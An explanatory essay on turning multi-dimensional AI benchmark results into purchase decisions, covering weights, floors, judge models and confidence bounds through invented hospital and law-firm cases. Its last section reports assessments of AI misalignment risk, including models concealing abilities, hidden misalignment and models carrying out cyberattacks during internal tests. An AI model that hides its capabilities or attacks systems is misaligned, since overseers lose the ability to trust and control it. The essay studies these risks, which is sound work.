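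Comparing a system's results across groups isn't enough to establish whether it is fair. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when representative data reflect real-world disparities. For example, suppose an assistant gets 95% of routine questions and 50% of difficult ones right, regardless of who asks. If a fifth of younger patients' questions are difficult and half of older patients' are, its accuracy is 86% for the younger group and 72.5% for the older one. Older patients get worse answers overall, even though the assistant is equally accurate for both groups on questions of the same type. The hospital needs the accuracy for each group, both overall and by question type, to see both facts before it decides what to do about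 them.

### Can people use so many numbers?

Most busy people won't have to read the profile or the file of item results. Once the hospital has chosen its weights, a spreadsheet can combine each assistant's results into one score for that use, and the managers can compare those scores. The detailed file is for the few people who check the calculation or want to ask a new question.

Someone still has to understand the dimensions well enough to weight them. Accounting research gives some evidence on how people treat measures. Accountants use "surrogation" to mean losing sight of a goal and acting as though the measure were the goal. For instance, a manager who is supposed to keep customers happy may come to care only about the satisfaction survey.

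Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in translation*, ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. They found less of it when managers' pay depended on several measures of a strategic goal. This supports publishing more than one number, but only indirectly. The measures all represented the same goal, whereas accuracy and speed are different goals, and the experiments varied what managers were paid for rather than what a report contained.

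Removing the money may not be enough to prevent surrogation. In the experiment behind *Surrogation*, a talk on the role of measurement and mental effort, managers treated a measure as the goal merely because it was there, even though their pay didn't depend on it. The proposed explanation is that thinking about the measure takes less effort than thinking about the goal. In a related study, published in *Management Science* in 2024, Black, Kirwan and colleagues recorded people's brain activity and found less surrogation in those who took longer to respond and showed more activity. This correlation doesn't prove that making people slow down would help. But these results suggest that a hospital could treat four scores as the goal, just as it might treat one, and forget about anything the four don't measure.

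Choosing the weights may itself reduce surrogation. In a later experiment, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers who had helped select a strategy were less prone to it. Setting weights is a narrower task than selecting a strategy, and none of these studies involved buying an AI system. Still, doctors who have argued about how much a made-up dose matters are probably less likely to forget what the score stands for than doctors who download a ranking.

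### Somebody will combine the results anyway

Readers can still make their own total when a report leaves one out. A journalist may average the columns, and a manager may count how many columns each product wins. Increasingly, the reader is a judge model, which compares two replies against a list of criteria and picks the better one.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, studied what such judges do when the criteria conflict. One of their examples compares two answers to a question about getting to campus. The first names two travel options and mentions the cost, while the second is shorter and picks a single option. If the two criteria that favor the first answer have weights of 0.35 each and the two that favor the second have 0.15 each, the first wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result, so neither answer is the winner unless the instructions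 specify how much each criterion counts.

More generally, let $x$ be the list of differences between two candidates on each criterion, and let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of weightings that the instructions allow. The instructions support choosing the first candidate only if

$$\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\ \sum_k w_k\,x_k>0$$

so that it wins under every permitted weighting. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for naming a winner without this support and without stating the extra assumption.

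In the simplest test, six open-weight models with reasoning switched off were given an exact list of which of five criteria each reply had met, so they didn't need to read the replies. The instructions allowed them to name a winner only if one reply was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and explicitly banned majority voting. The models made no mistakes on the 2,566 pairs with a clear winner or the 289 ties. On the other 1,345 pairs, where each reply was better on at least one criterion, they wrongly named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model.

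Some of these choices depended on the order of the replies. But in 577 cases, a judge chose the same reply after Pan and colleagues swapped the order, and that reply always met more criteria than the other. These consistent choices matched the banned rule, which amounts to giving every criterion equal weight.

Reasoning mostly fixed this, as three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements on a similar test. But it didn't solve the problem of missing instructions. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the actual replies in 400 presentations where the criteria conflicted. Under the explicit rule, it never named a winner. When the instructions didn't specify any trade-off, it named a winner in 176 presentations, and in 119 of those (29.8% of all 400) it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. The required output format also changed between the two conditions,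 so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

If an evaluator leaves out the total, readers and judge models will often combine the scores themselves, using equal weights. It is safer to publish the full results with an example total for a named use and the weights behind it, so that readers can see that the total depends on the choice of weights. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should have it score each criterion separately, then use ordinary software to combine the scores by the declared rule.

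The rule does not determine how a model scores each criterion. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the explicit rule and 23 pairs on which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. The model named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements. It followed the rule in all 16, but it had scored the criteria differently from the raters, and its scores did not conflict.

Raters' scores aren't interchangeable either. In 2,707 comparisons, the same rule's result differed from a rater's overall preference 0.6% of the time when it used that rater's own scores for each criterion, and 28.8% of the time when it used the average scores of three other raters. A hospital that applies its own weights to somebody else's ratings may therefore get a ranking its own doctors disagree with. It should have its own staff grade a sample for dimensions that depend on judgement, such as tone or helpfulness.

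### Choosing the weights after the results

Manheim discusses a more radical postponement, where the evaluator chooses the metric, or only its weights, after seeing the results. Developers then face much the same uncertainty as with secret weights. The evaluator can also respond to gaming. Suppose the hospital notices that assistant B became faster because its developer removed a step that checked the answers. The hospital can then give speed a low weight or leave it out of the score. A developer who expects this has less reason to remove the step.

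Postponing the weighting has serious drawbacks. A developer who worked hard on speed may reasonably feel cheated if speed turns out not to count. The person choosing the weights may be dishonest, or may sincerely pick weights that justify a decision already made. Developers also get feedback late, so it does less to guide their work.

Cherry-picking would be easy with the hospital's three assistants:

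| Weights for accuracy, declining to guess, safety and speed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 85 | 76 | 70.2 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 73.5 | 76 | 75.7 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 69.5 | 78 | 80.1 |

All three sets of weights look reasonable, and each produces a different winner. A manager who wanted to buy from a particular vendor could therefore justify it by choosing the weights that favor that vendor. If the profiles are published, a losing vendor can recompute the scores and show that the result depends on the weights, but no one can tell from the profiles which weights the manager would have chosen honestly.

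Manheim suggests limiting the evaluator's discretion. The evaluator could fix the list of measures beforehand and later choose only their weights, or only which measures to discard. Announcing the procedure in advance and having an uninvolved third party make the choice also help. A random draw by a method fixed beforehand removes the discretion, but random weights won't match what the hospital needs.

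### When to fix the rule

Raza and colleagues want evaluators to declare weights before scoring, to prevent cherry-picking. Manheim sees an advantage in waiting, to prevent gaming. A buyer can get most of both benefits by fixing the rule after the developers have finished their products and the use is known, but before seeing the results that will decide the purchase. For the hospital, the order would be:

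1. The evaluator publishes the profiles and item results.
2. The hospital decides whether a doctor will review the replies, and asks vendors to submit a finished version.
3. It writes down its weights, its floors and what it will do if the result is too close to call, and gives a dated copy to someone with no part in the purchase.
4. It tests those versions on new questions from its own patients and applies the rule.

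The vendors can't tailor their products to weights that don't exist yet, and the hospital can't adjust the weights to suit the final scores. Developers also get feedback from the published profiles before any hospital buys. The protection against tailoring weakens if the hospital uses the same weights for each year's purchase, because vendors will learn them.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* works through a similar procedure for an invented law firm that is considering an AI research assistant. The firm develops its instructions and scoring rules on old files and sets aside 400 later requests, half about termination clauses and half about reasonable notice. Before opening them, it decides that using the assistant with a lawyer's review would be justified if the upper 95% confidence limit for the rate of serious defects is below 3% and no final memo contains a citation that can't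 be found. The firm will reject a use if the lower limit is above 3% or if such a citation remains, and will treat results that meet neither standard as unresolved.

The constructed results include all three outcomes:

| Test (invented) | Memos with defects after review | Confidence limit | Citations that can't be found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses | 1 of 200 | Upper limit 2.35% | 0 | Accept |
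| Termination clauses, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 2 of 200 | Upper limit 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice | 18 of 200 | Lower limit 5.90% | 2 | Reject |

Under the written rule, the firm can't respond to 2 defects in 200 by relaxing the limit, even slightly, or by pooling the two termination-clause tests. It has to collect more cases if it wants an answer. It also can't make the reasonable-notice use pass by redefining it to cover only the requests that happened to go well. Somebody still has to decide whether a borderline citation supports its claim, so the firm should record those decisions and publish the defect rates as well as the verdicts.

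The hospital's managers may have seen the public profiles before they set the weights. An assistant that did well on the public tests will probably do well on the new questions too, so the managers could guess which weights would favor a particular vendor. Somebody who hasn't studied the profiles should therefore set the weights. That person could ask doctors, without mentioning any vendor, how many extra seconds they would wait to avoid one made-up answer.

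Doctors may not be able to give exact weights, but a range can be enough. Pan and colleagues tested this on 30,425 comparisons in which people judged AI conversations on four criteria and gave an overall verdict. In 78.0% of the comparisons, one conversation was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so it won without any weights. When each weight could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.40 and the winner had to lead under every allowed weighting, 80.5% of the comparisons had a winner. The additional decisions disagreed with people's overall verdicts 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the decisions made without weights.

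Another approach is to infer the range from a few example choices. With up to four examples from each of 80 raters, Pan and colleagues could settle another 2.3% of comparisons in a different dataset. Of the 106 new decisions they could check against a clear preference, 16 were wrong. Two raters made choices that no set of weights could explain. A hospital that tries this should check the inferred weights against further choices by the same doctors before it writes them into the rule.

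## Take the decision

The hospital has decided that replies will go straight to patients, and the vendors have submitted finished versions. Suppose the three assistants get the same scores on new questions from the hospital's own patients as they did before. Turning those profiles into a purchase takes six steps:

1. Name the options and the use.
2. Drop any option that another one beats on every dimension.
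3. Drop any option that falls below a floor.
4. Combine the remaining scores with the weights for this use.
5. Check how far the weights, floors and scores could move before the choice changes.
6. Record the choice and the reasons for it.

The options should include buying nothing. A weighted mean always ranks one candidate first, even if every candidate is worse than the nurses' phone line that patients use now. The hospital can check for this by scoring the nurses' answers to the same questions.

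### Dominance and floors

An option that loses to another on every dimension can't win under any weights, because no term in its weighted sum is larger than the matching term in its rival's. None of the three assistants loses to another in this way. A is best on accuracy, safety and speed but worst at declining to guess, while C is worst on the first three and best at declining to guess. Suppose the hospital also considers an assistant that scores 50 on speed and 60 on everything else. B and C both beat it on every dimension, so the hospital can rule it out immediately. This is safe only if the dimensions cover everything the hospital cares about. If the weaker assistant costs a tenth as much, for example, price has to be a dimension too.

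The hospital has set floors of 70 on declining to guess and on safety for unreviewed replies. A scores 40 on declining to guess, so it is ruled out. B and C pass both floors, and C wins, 80.1 to 78.

The floor didn't change the winner here, since A's weighted mean of 69.5 would have put it last anyway. But it protects the hospital from choosing an assistant that scores 69 for declining to guess and 100 for everything else. That assistant's weighted mean would be 87.6, well above C's.

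No cut-off on the weighted mean can do the floor's job. Take a floor $f$ below 100 on a dimension with weight $w$, where $w$ is between 0 and 1. Assistant X scores just under $f$ on that dimension and 100 on the rest. Assistant Y scores exactly $f$ on everything, so it meets the floor. Ignoring X's tiny shortfall, the gap between their means is

$$[\,wf+100(1-w)\,]-f=(1-w)(100-f)>0$$

X fails the floor but has a higher mean than Y, so any cut-off on the mean that admits Y also admits X. This is a variation on the proof in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. A very high cut-off would guarantee the floor, but it would reject both B and C. With a weight of 0.3 on safety, only a mean of at least 91 ensures a safety score of 70.

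A floor should also allow for chance, so the paper recommends comparing it with a confidence bound instead of the measured rate. C scored 75 for safety. If that is the percentage of test questions it handled safely, the hospital needs a little over 200 questions before the lower 95% confidence bound is above the floor of 70.

Rare, serious errors require far more evidence. If $n$ independent cases contain no errors at all, the upper limit on the error rate is

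$$U=1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With no dangerous doses in 300 replies, the true rate could still be 1%. To get the limit down to 0.1%, the hospital would need 2,995 replies without a single dangerous dose, and more if many of the questions came from the same few patients.

### What a weight refers to

The hospital gave safety a weight of 0.3 and declining to guess a weight of 0.4. If each dimension runs from 0 for the worst result under consideration to 1 for the best, its weight is the value of moving from 0 to 1. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explain in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* why it is wrong to read a weight as the importance of the quality itself. Safety could matter more to the hospital than anything else and still deserve a small weight, if all the candidates are about equally safe.

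Suppose an analyst rescales the scores of the two remaining assistants so that the worse gets 0 and the better gets 100 on each dimension. To keep the same trade-offs, the analyst has to multiply each old weight by the gap it now covers, then divide by the total so that the new weights add up to 1:

| Dimension | Gap between B and C | Old weight | Weight after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 points | 0.2 | 0.20 |
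| Declining to guess | 15 points | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| Safety | 5 points | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Speed | 4 points | 0.1 | 0.04 |

With the new weights, C still wins, by 61 to 39. If the analyst forgets to adjust the weights, B wins by 60 to 40, and the hospital buys a different product even though nobody's priorities have changed.

Asking doctors "how important is safety?" therefore produces a number with no clear meaning. A common alternative, swing weighting, gives them a range for each dimension. The doctors imagine an assistant at the bottom of every range and choose which dimension they would raise to the top first. That improvement gets 100 points, and they rate the others against it. For the ranges in the table, the hospital's weights correspond to 100 points for declining to guess, 33 for accuracy, 25 for safety and 7 for speed. To avoid showing the doctors any results, the hospital could use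 a range of 50 to 100 on every dimension instead of taking the ranges from the candidates, as long as the doctors know they are rating improvements from 50 to 100.

Another method, conjoint analysis, is common in market research. People choose between made-up products with different combinations of features, and a statistical model works out how much each feature contributed to their choices. Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes using it to set benchmark weights. If $\beta_{h,k\ell}$ is the value that person $h$ places on level $\ell$ of dimension $k$, the person's total for that dimension is

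$$u_{h,k}=\sum_{\ell}\beta_{h,k\ell}$$

and a function $g$ turns this total into a weight.

The approach suits people who find it easier to choose than to give numbers. However, this formula's results depend on the zero point, which analysts have to set by convention because only differences between levels affect people's choices. Under one common convention, the values for each dimension add up to zero, so every dimension gets the same weight. The gap between a dimension's best and worst levels is a safer measure of its weight, and it has the same meaning as a swing weight.

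The choice of $g$ also affects the weights. Suppose the totals for two dimensions are 2 and 1. If weights are proportional to the totals, the first dimension gets 67% of the weight. With the exponential function, one of Waggoner's suggestions, it gets 73%, which rises to 88% if a change of units doubles both totals. Waggoner's conditions require the relative weights to stay the same under such a change, so proportional weights are the better choice. The framework is theoretical, so its weights should be checked against further choices, like any other inferred weights.

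### Several people's weights

Doctors, patients and managers will probably want different weights. Waggoner combines them with an average, in which $a_h$ is how much say group $h$ has:

$$\bar w_k=\frac{\sum_h a_h\,w_{hk}}{\sum_h a_h}$$

Suppose the hospital got its weights this way, by giving three groups an equal say:

| Group (invented) | Accuracy | Declining to guess | Safety | Speed | C's lead over B |
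|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 2.05 |
| Patients' representatives | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 4.55 |
| Managers | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.10 |

Because the score is a weighted sum, C's lead under the average weights is the average of its leads under each group's weights. The managers slightly prefer B, but they would need about 92% of the influence over the weights for B to win. In this case, the hospital doesn't need to decide how much influence each group should have.

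Averaging rewards exaggeration. If the managers knew the scores and put all their weight on accuracy, C would trail B by 10 under their weights and by 1.1 on average, so B would win instead. This is another reason to collect the weights before anyone sees the results. The hospital should also keep each group's weights on file, since the average alone would hide the managers' disagreement.

### How far the weights can move

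C leads B by 2.1 points. Let $d_k$ be C's score minus B's on dimension $k$. These differences are −10 for accuracy, +15 for declining to guess, −5 for safety and −4 for speed. Moving an amount $t$ of weight from dimension $j$ to dimension $k$ changes C's lead by $t(d_k-d_j)$, so the lead disappears at

$$t=\frac{2.1}{d_j-d_k}$$

as long as $d_j$ is larger than $d_k$ and dimension $j$ has that much weight to give.

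For a move from declining to guess to accuracy, $t$ is 2.1 / 25 = 0.084. The hospital can work out similar limits for the other weights, the floors and the scores:

| What changes | B becomes the choice when |
|---|---|
| Weight moves from declining to guess to accuracy | Accuracy's weight passes 0.284 |
| Weight moves from declining to guess to safety | Safety's weight passes 0.405 |
| Weight moves from declining to guess to speed | Speed's weight passes 0.211 |
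| The hospital raises the safety floor | The floor passes 75 |
| A new version of C guesses more often | Its score for declining to guess drops below 89.75 |

As long as declining to guess keeps its 40% weight, moving weight among accuracy, safety and speed can't put B ahead of C. Even if accuracy were given all the weight of the other two, the assistants would tie at 80. So the managers should discuss whether 40% is right instead of debating speed against safety.

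The scores can also be wrong. If each has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, C's lead has a standard error of about 1.5 points and a 95% interval from −0.9 to 5.1. The hospital can't be sure that C is better, even with its own weights. More test questions would narrow the interval, but they may not be worth their cost. When two options are this close, choosing the wrong one probably does little harm by the hospital's own standards, so it could choose the cheaper one if it wrote down that rule beforehand.

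The record of the decision should include what the choice depends on. For example, "We chose C for unreviewed replies because it rarely guesses. We will retest if the vendor changes the model, and reconsider if its score for declining to guess falls below 90." If a later version of C gains 12 points on speed but loses 9 on declining to guess, someone who finds only "C, 80.1" in the file won't know that B is now the better purchase.

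### A verdict for each use

C's scores are averages over everything patients ask, so C might be good enough for questions about appointments but not for questions about drug doses. The hospital can decide on each use separately. The invented law firm in *When benchmark inferences do not compose* does this with its research assistant. The firm applies the rule it wrote beforehand, which allows at most 3% defective memos and no citations that can't be found.

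A memo counts as defective if a citation can't be found, if a cited passage doesn't support the point attached to it, or if the memo omits an authority from a list that two lawyers drew up before seeing any drafts. The firm tests 200 requests of each type, once normally and once with irrelevant cases near the top of the search results. Scorers count the defective memos before and after the review:

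| Use (invented) | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Net reduction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 97% | Supported |
| Termination clauses, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 96% | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | 65% | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | 61% | Defeated |
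| A later model or database | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown | Unresolved |

The drafts for the two types of request are similar in quality, but the lawyers catch far fewer of the defects in the memos on reasonable notice. If the firm had measured the review only on termination clauses and assumed it worked equally well elsewhere, it would have expected one or two defective memos on reasonable notice instead of 18. A hospital that plans to rely on doctors' reviews also has to measure them for each kind of question.

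The ban on unfindable citations is a rule for deciding, and meeting it doesn't prove that such citations never occur. If none are found in 200 memos, the formula for zero observed errors gives an upper limit of about 1.5% on the share of memos that contain one.

The local test also makes the developer's benchmark score largely irrelevant to this decision, because the firm has measured the defects themselves. The firm tested only one assistant, so it can't know whether a higher benchmark score would have meant fewer defects, but it doesn't need to. The benchmark is still useful for choosing which assistants to test.

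Even after a result of "supported", the firm still has to choose whether to use no assistant, use one only to suggest searches, let it draft memos with a line-by-line review, or let it draft them with a lighter check. The choice depends on lawyers' time, confidentiality and professional duties as well as defects.

### Floors are judgements too

Somebody has to decide where to set a floor, even though floors can look more objective than weights because an option either passes or fails. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. The paper identifies four choices that affect whether a system passes: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and where to set the thresholds. An evaluator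 who refuses to combine the metrics still has to balance them, because setting a strict threshold on one metric and a lenient one on another gives priority to the metric with the strict threshold.

One of their examples is an app for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. The app's makers claimed an accuracy of 99.8%. If 2 in every 1,000 people tested had melanoma, an app that told everyone they didn't have it would be just as accurate. Requiring a minimum recall, the share of melanomas the app finds, would exclude such an app. But an app that flagged everybody would meet that requirement, so the evaluator also needs to set a minimum precision, the share of flagged cases that are melanoma.

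Suppose one hospital requires an app to have at least 95% recall and 10% precision, and another requires at least 80% and 50%. An app that only just meets the first hospital's minimums misses one melanoma in 20 and raises nine false alarms for every melanoma it finds. An app that only just meets the second's misses four times as many melanomas but raises only one false alarm for every melanoma it finds. The two hospitals have weighed missed cancers against false alarms differently, though neither has written down a weight.

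The right floor also depends on the app's job. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that an app that replaces dermatologists' yearly checks of high-risk patients should outperform the dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might not need to. A requirement to be "as good as a human" also doesn't specify whether that means an average doctor or the best one. The researchers expect the technical standards now being prepared to leave these questions to developers. But the Act requires developers to list their metrics, justify them, and state the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups. The hospital should likewise write down why it chose 70 and not 60 or 80.

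A second weakness of floors is that a small difference in score can decide whether an assistant passes. With a safety floor of 70, an assistant that scores 69 fails and one that scores 71 passes, although the difference may be chance. Requiring the lower confidence limit to reach the floor makes it less likely that an unsafe assistant passes, but it also rejects more good ones. With 500 questions, an assistant whose true safety score is 72 would then fail about three times in four. Floors also encourage developers to concentrate their effort near the line, because a developer at 68 has much to gain from two more points, while one at 75 gains nothing further from the floor. Ranking the assistants that pass by a weighted mean gives the second developer some reason to keep improving.

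The law firm's "unresolved" verdict softens the cliff by leaving room to collect more evidence. Another way is to decide reply by reply. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* compares the cost of accepting an answer with the cost of checking it. Suppose an answer has a probability $q$ of being right, a wrong answer costs $L$, a review costs $c$, and an answer is still wrong after review with probability $r$. Accepting it costs $(1-q)L$ on average and reviewing it costs $c+rL$, so review is cheaper when

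$$q<1-r-\frac{c}{L}$$

If a wrong reply costs 50 times as much as a review and 1% of reviewed replies are still wrong, doctors should review any reply that is less than 97% likely to be right. The hospital could then use C's replies to most questions without review and send the rest to a doctor. This works only if C's stated confidence is reliable, which the hospital would have to test.

### The reason behind a one-word verdict

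A pass also omits how an option passed, which can matter more than the margin by which it passed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a 186-page assessment of the risks from its models. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The report bases its argument on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's precautions would probably prevent catastrophic harm from other kinds of misalignment.

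Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for the evaluation group METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

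The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions.

Both parties chose the same word, so a reader who saw only the verdicts would think they agreed. An invented calculation shows why their reasons matter. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to attempt serious harm, to be capable of it, and to get past the safeguards:

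| Model (invented) | Attempts it | Is capable of it | Gets past safeguards | Risk now | Risk if capability rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| Good alignment | 0.2% | 50% | 50% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The two models are equally risky today. The first model's low capability makes up for its poor alignment, much as A's accuracy makes up for its guessing when the scores are simply averaged. If the next model is more capable and nothing else changes, the first risk becomes 50 times as large, while the second stays the same.

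Developers are trying to make each model more capable, so a verdict that rests on limited capability may not last long. Anthropic acknowledges that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company's staff were already heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D.

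SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's own rating also changed, rising from "very low" in February to "low" in August, and that Anthropic attributed the change to incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Whoever assesses the next model needs to know which of the eight claims those incidents weakened and which depend on limited capability, because those are the claims to retest first.
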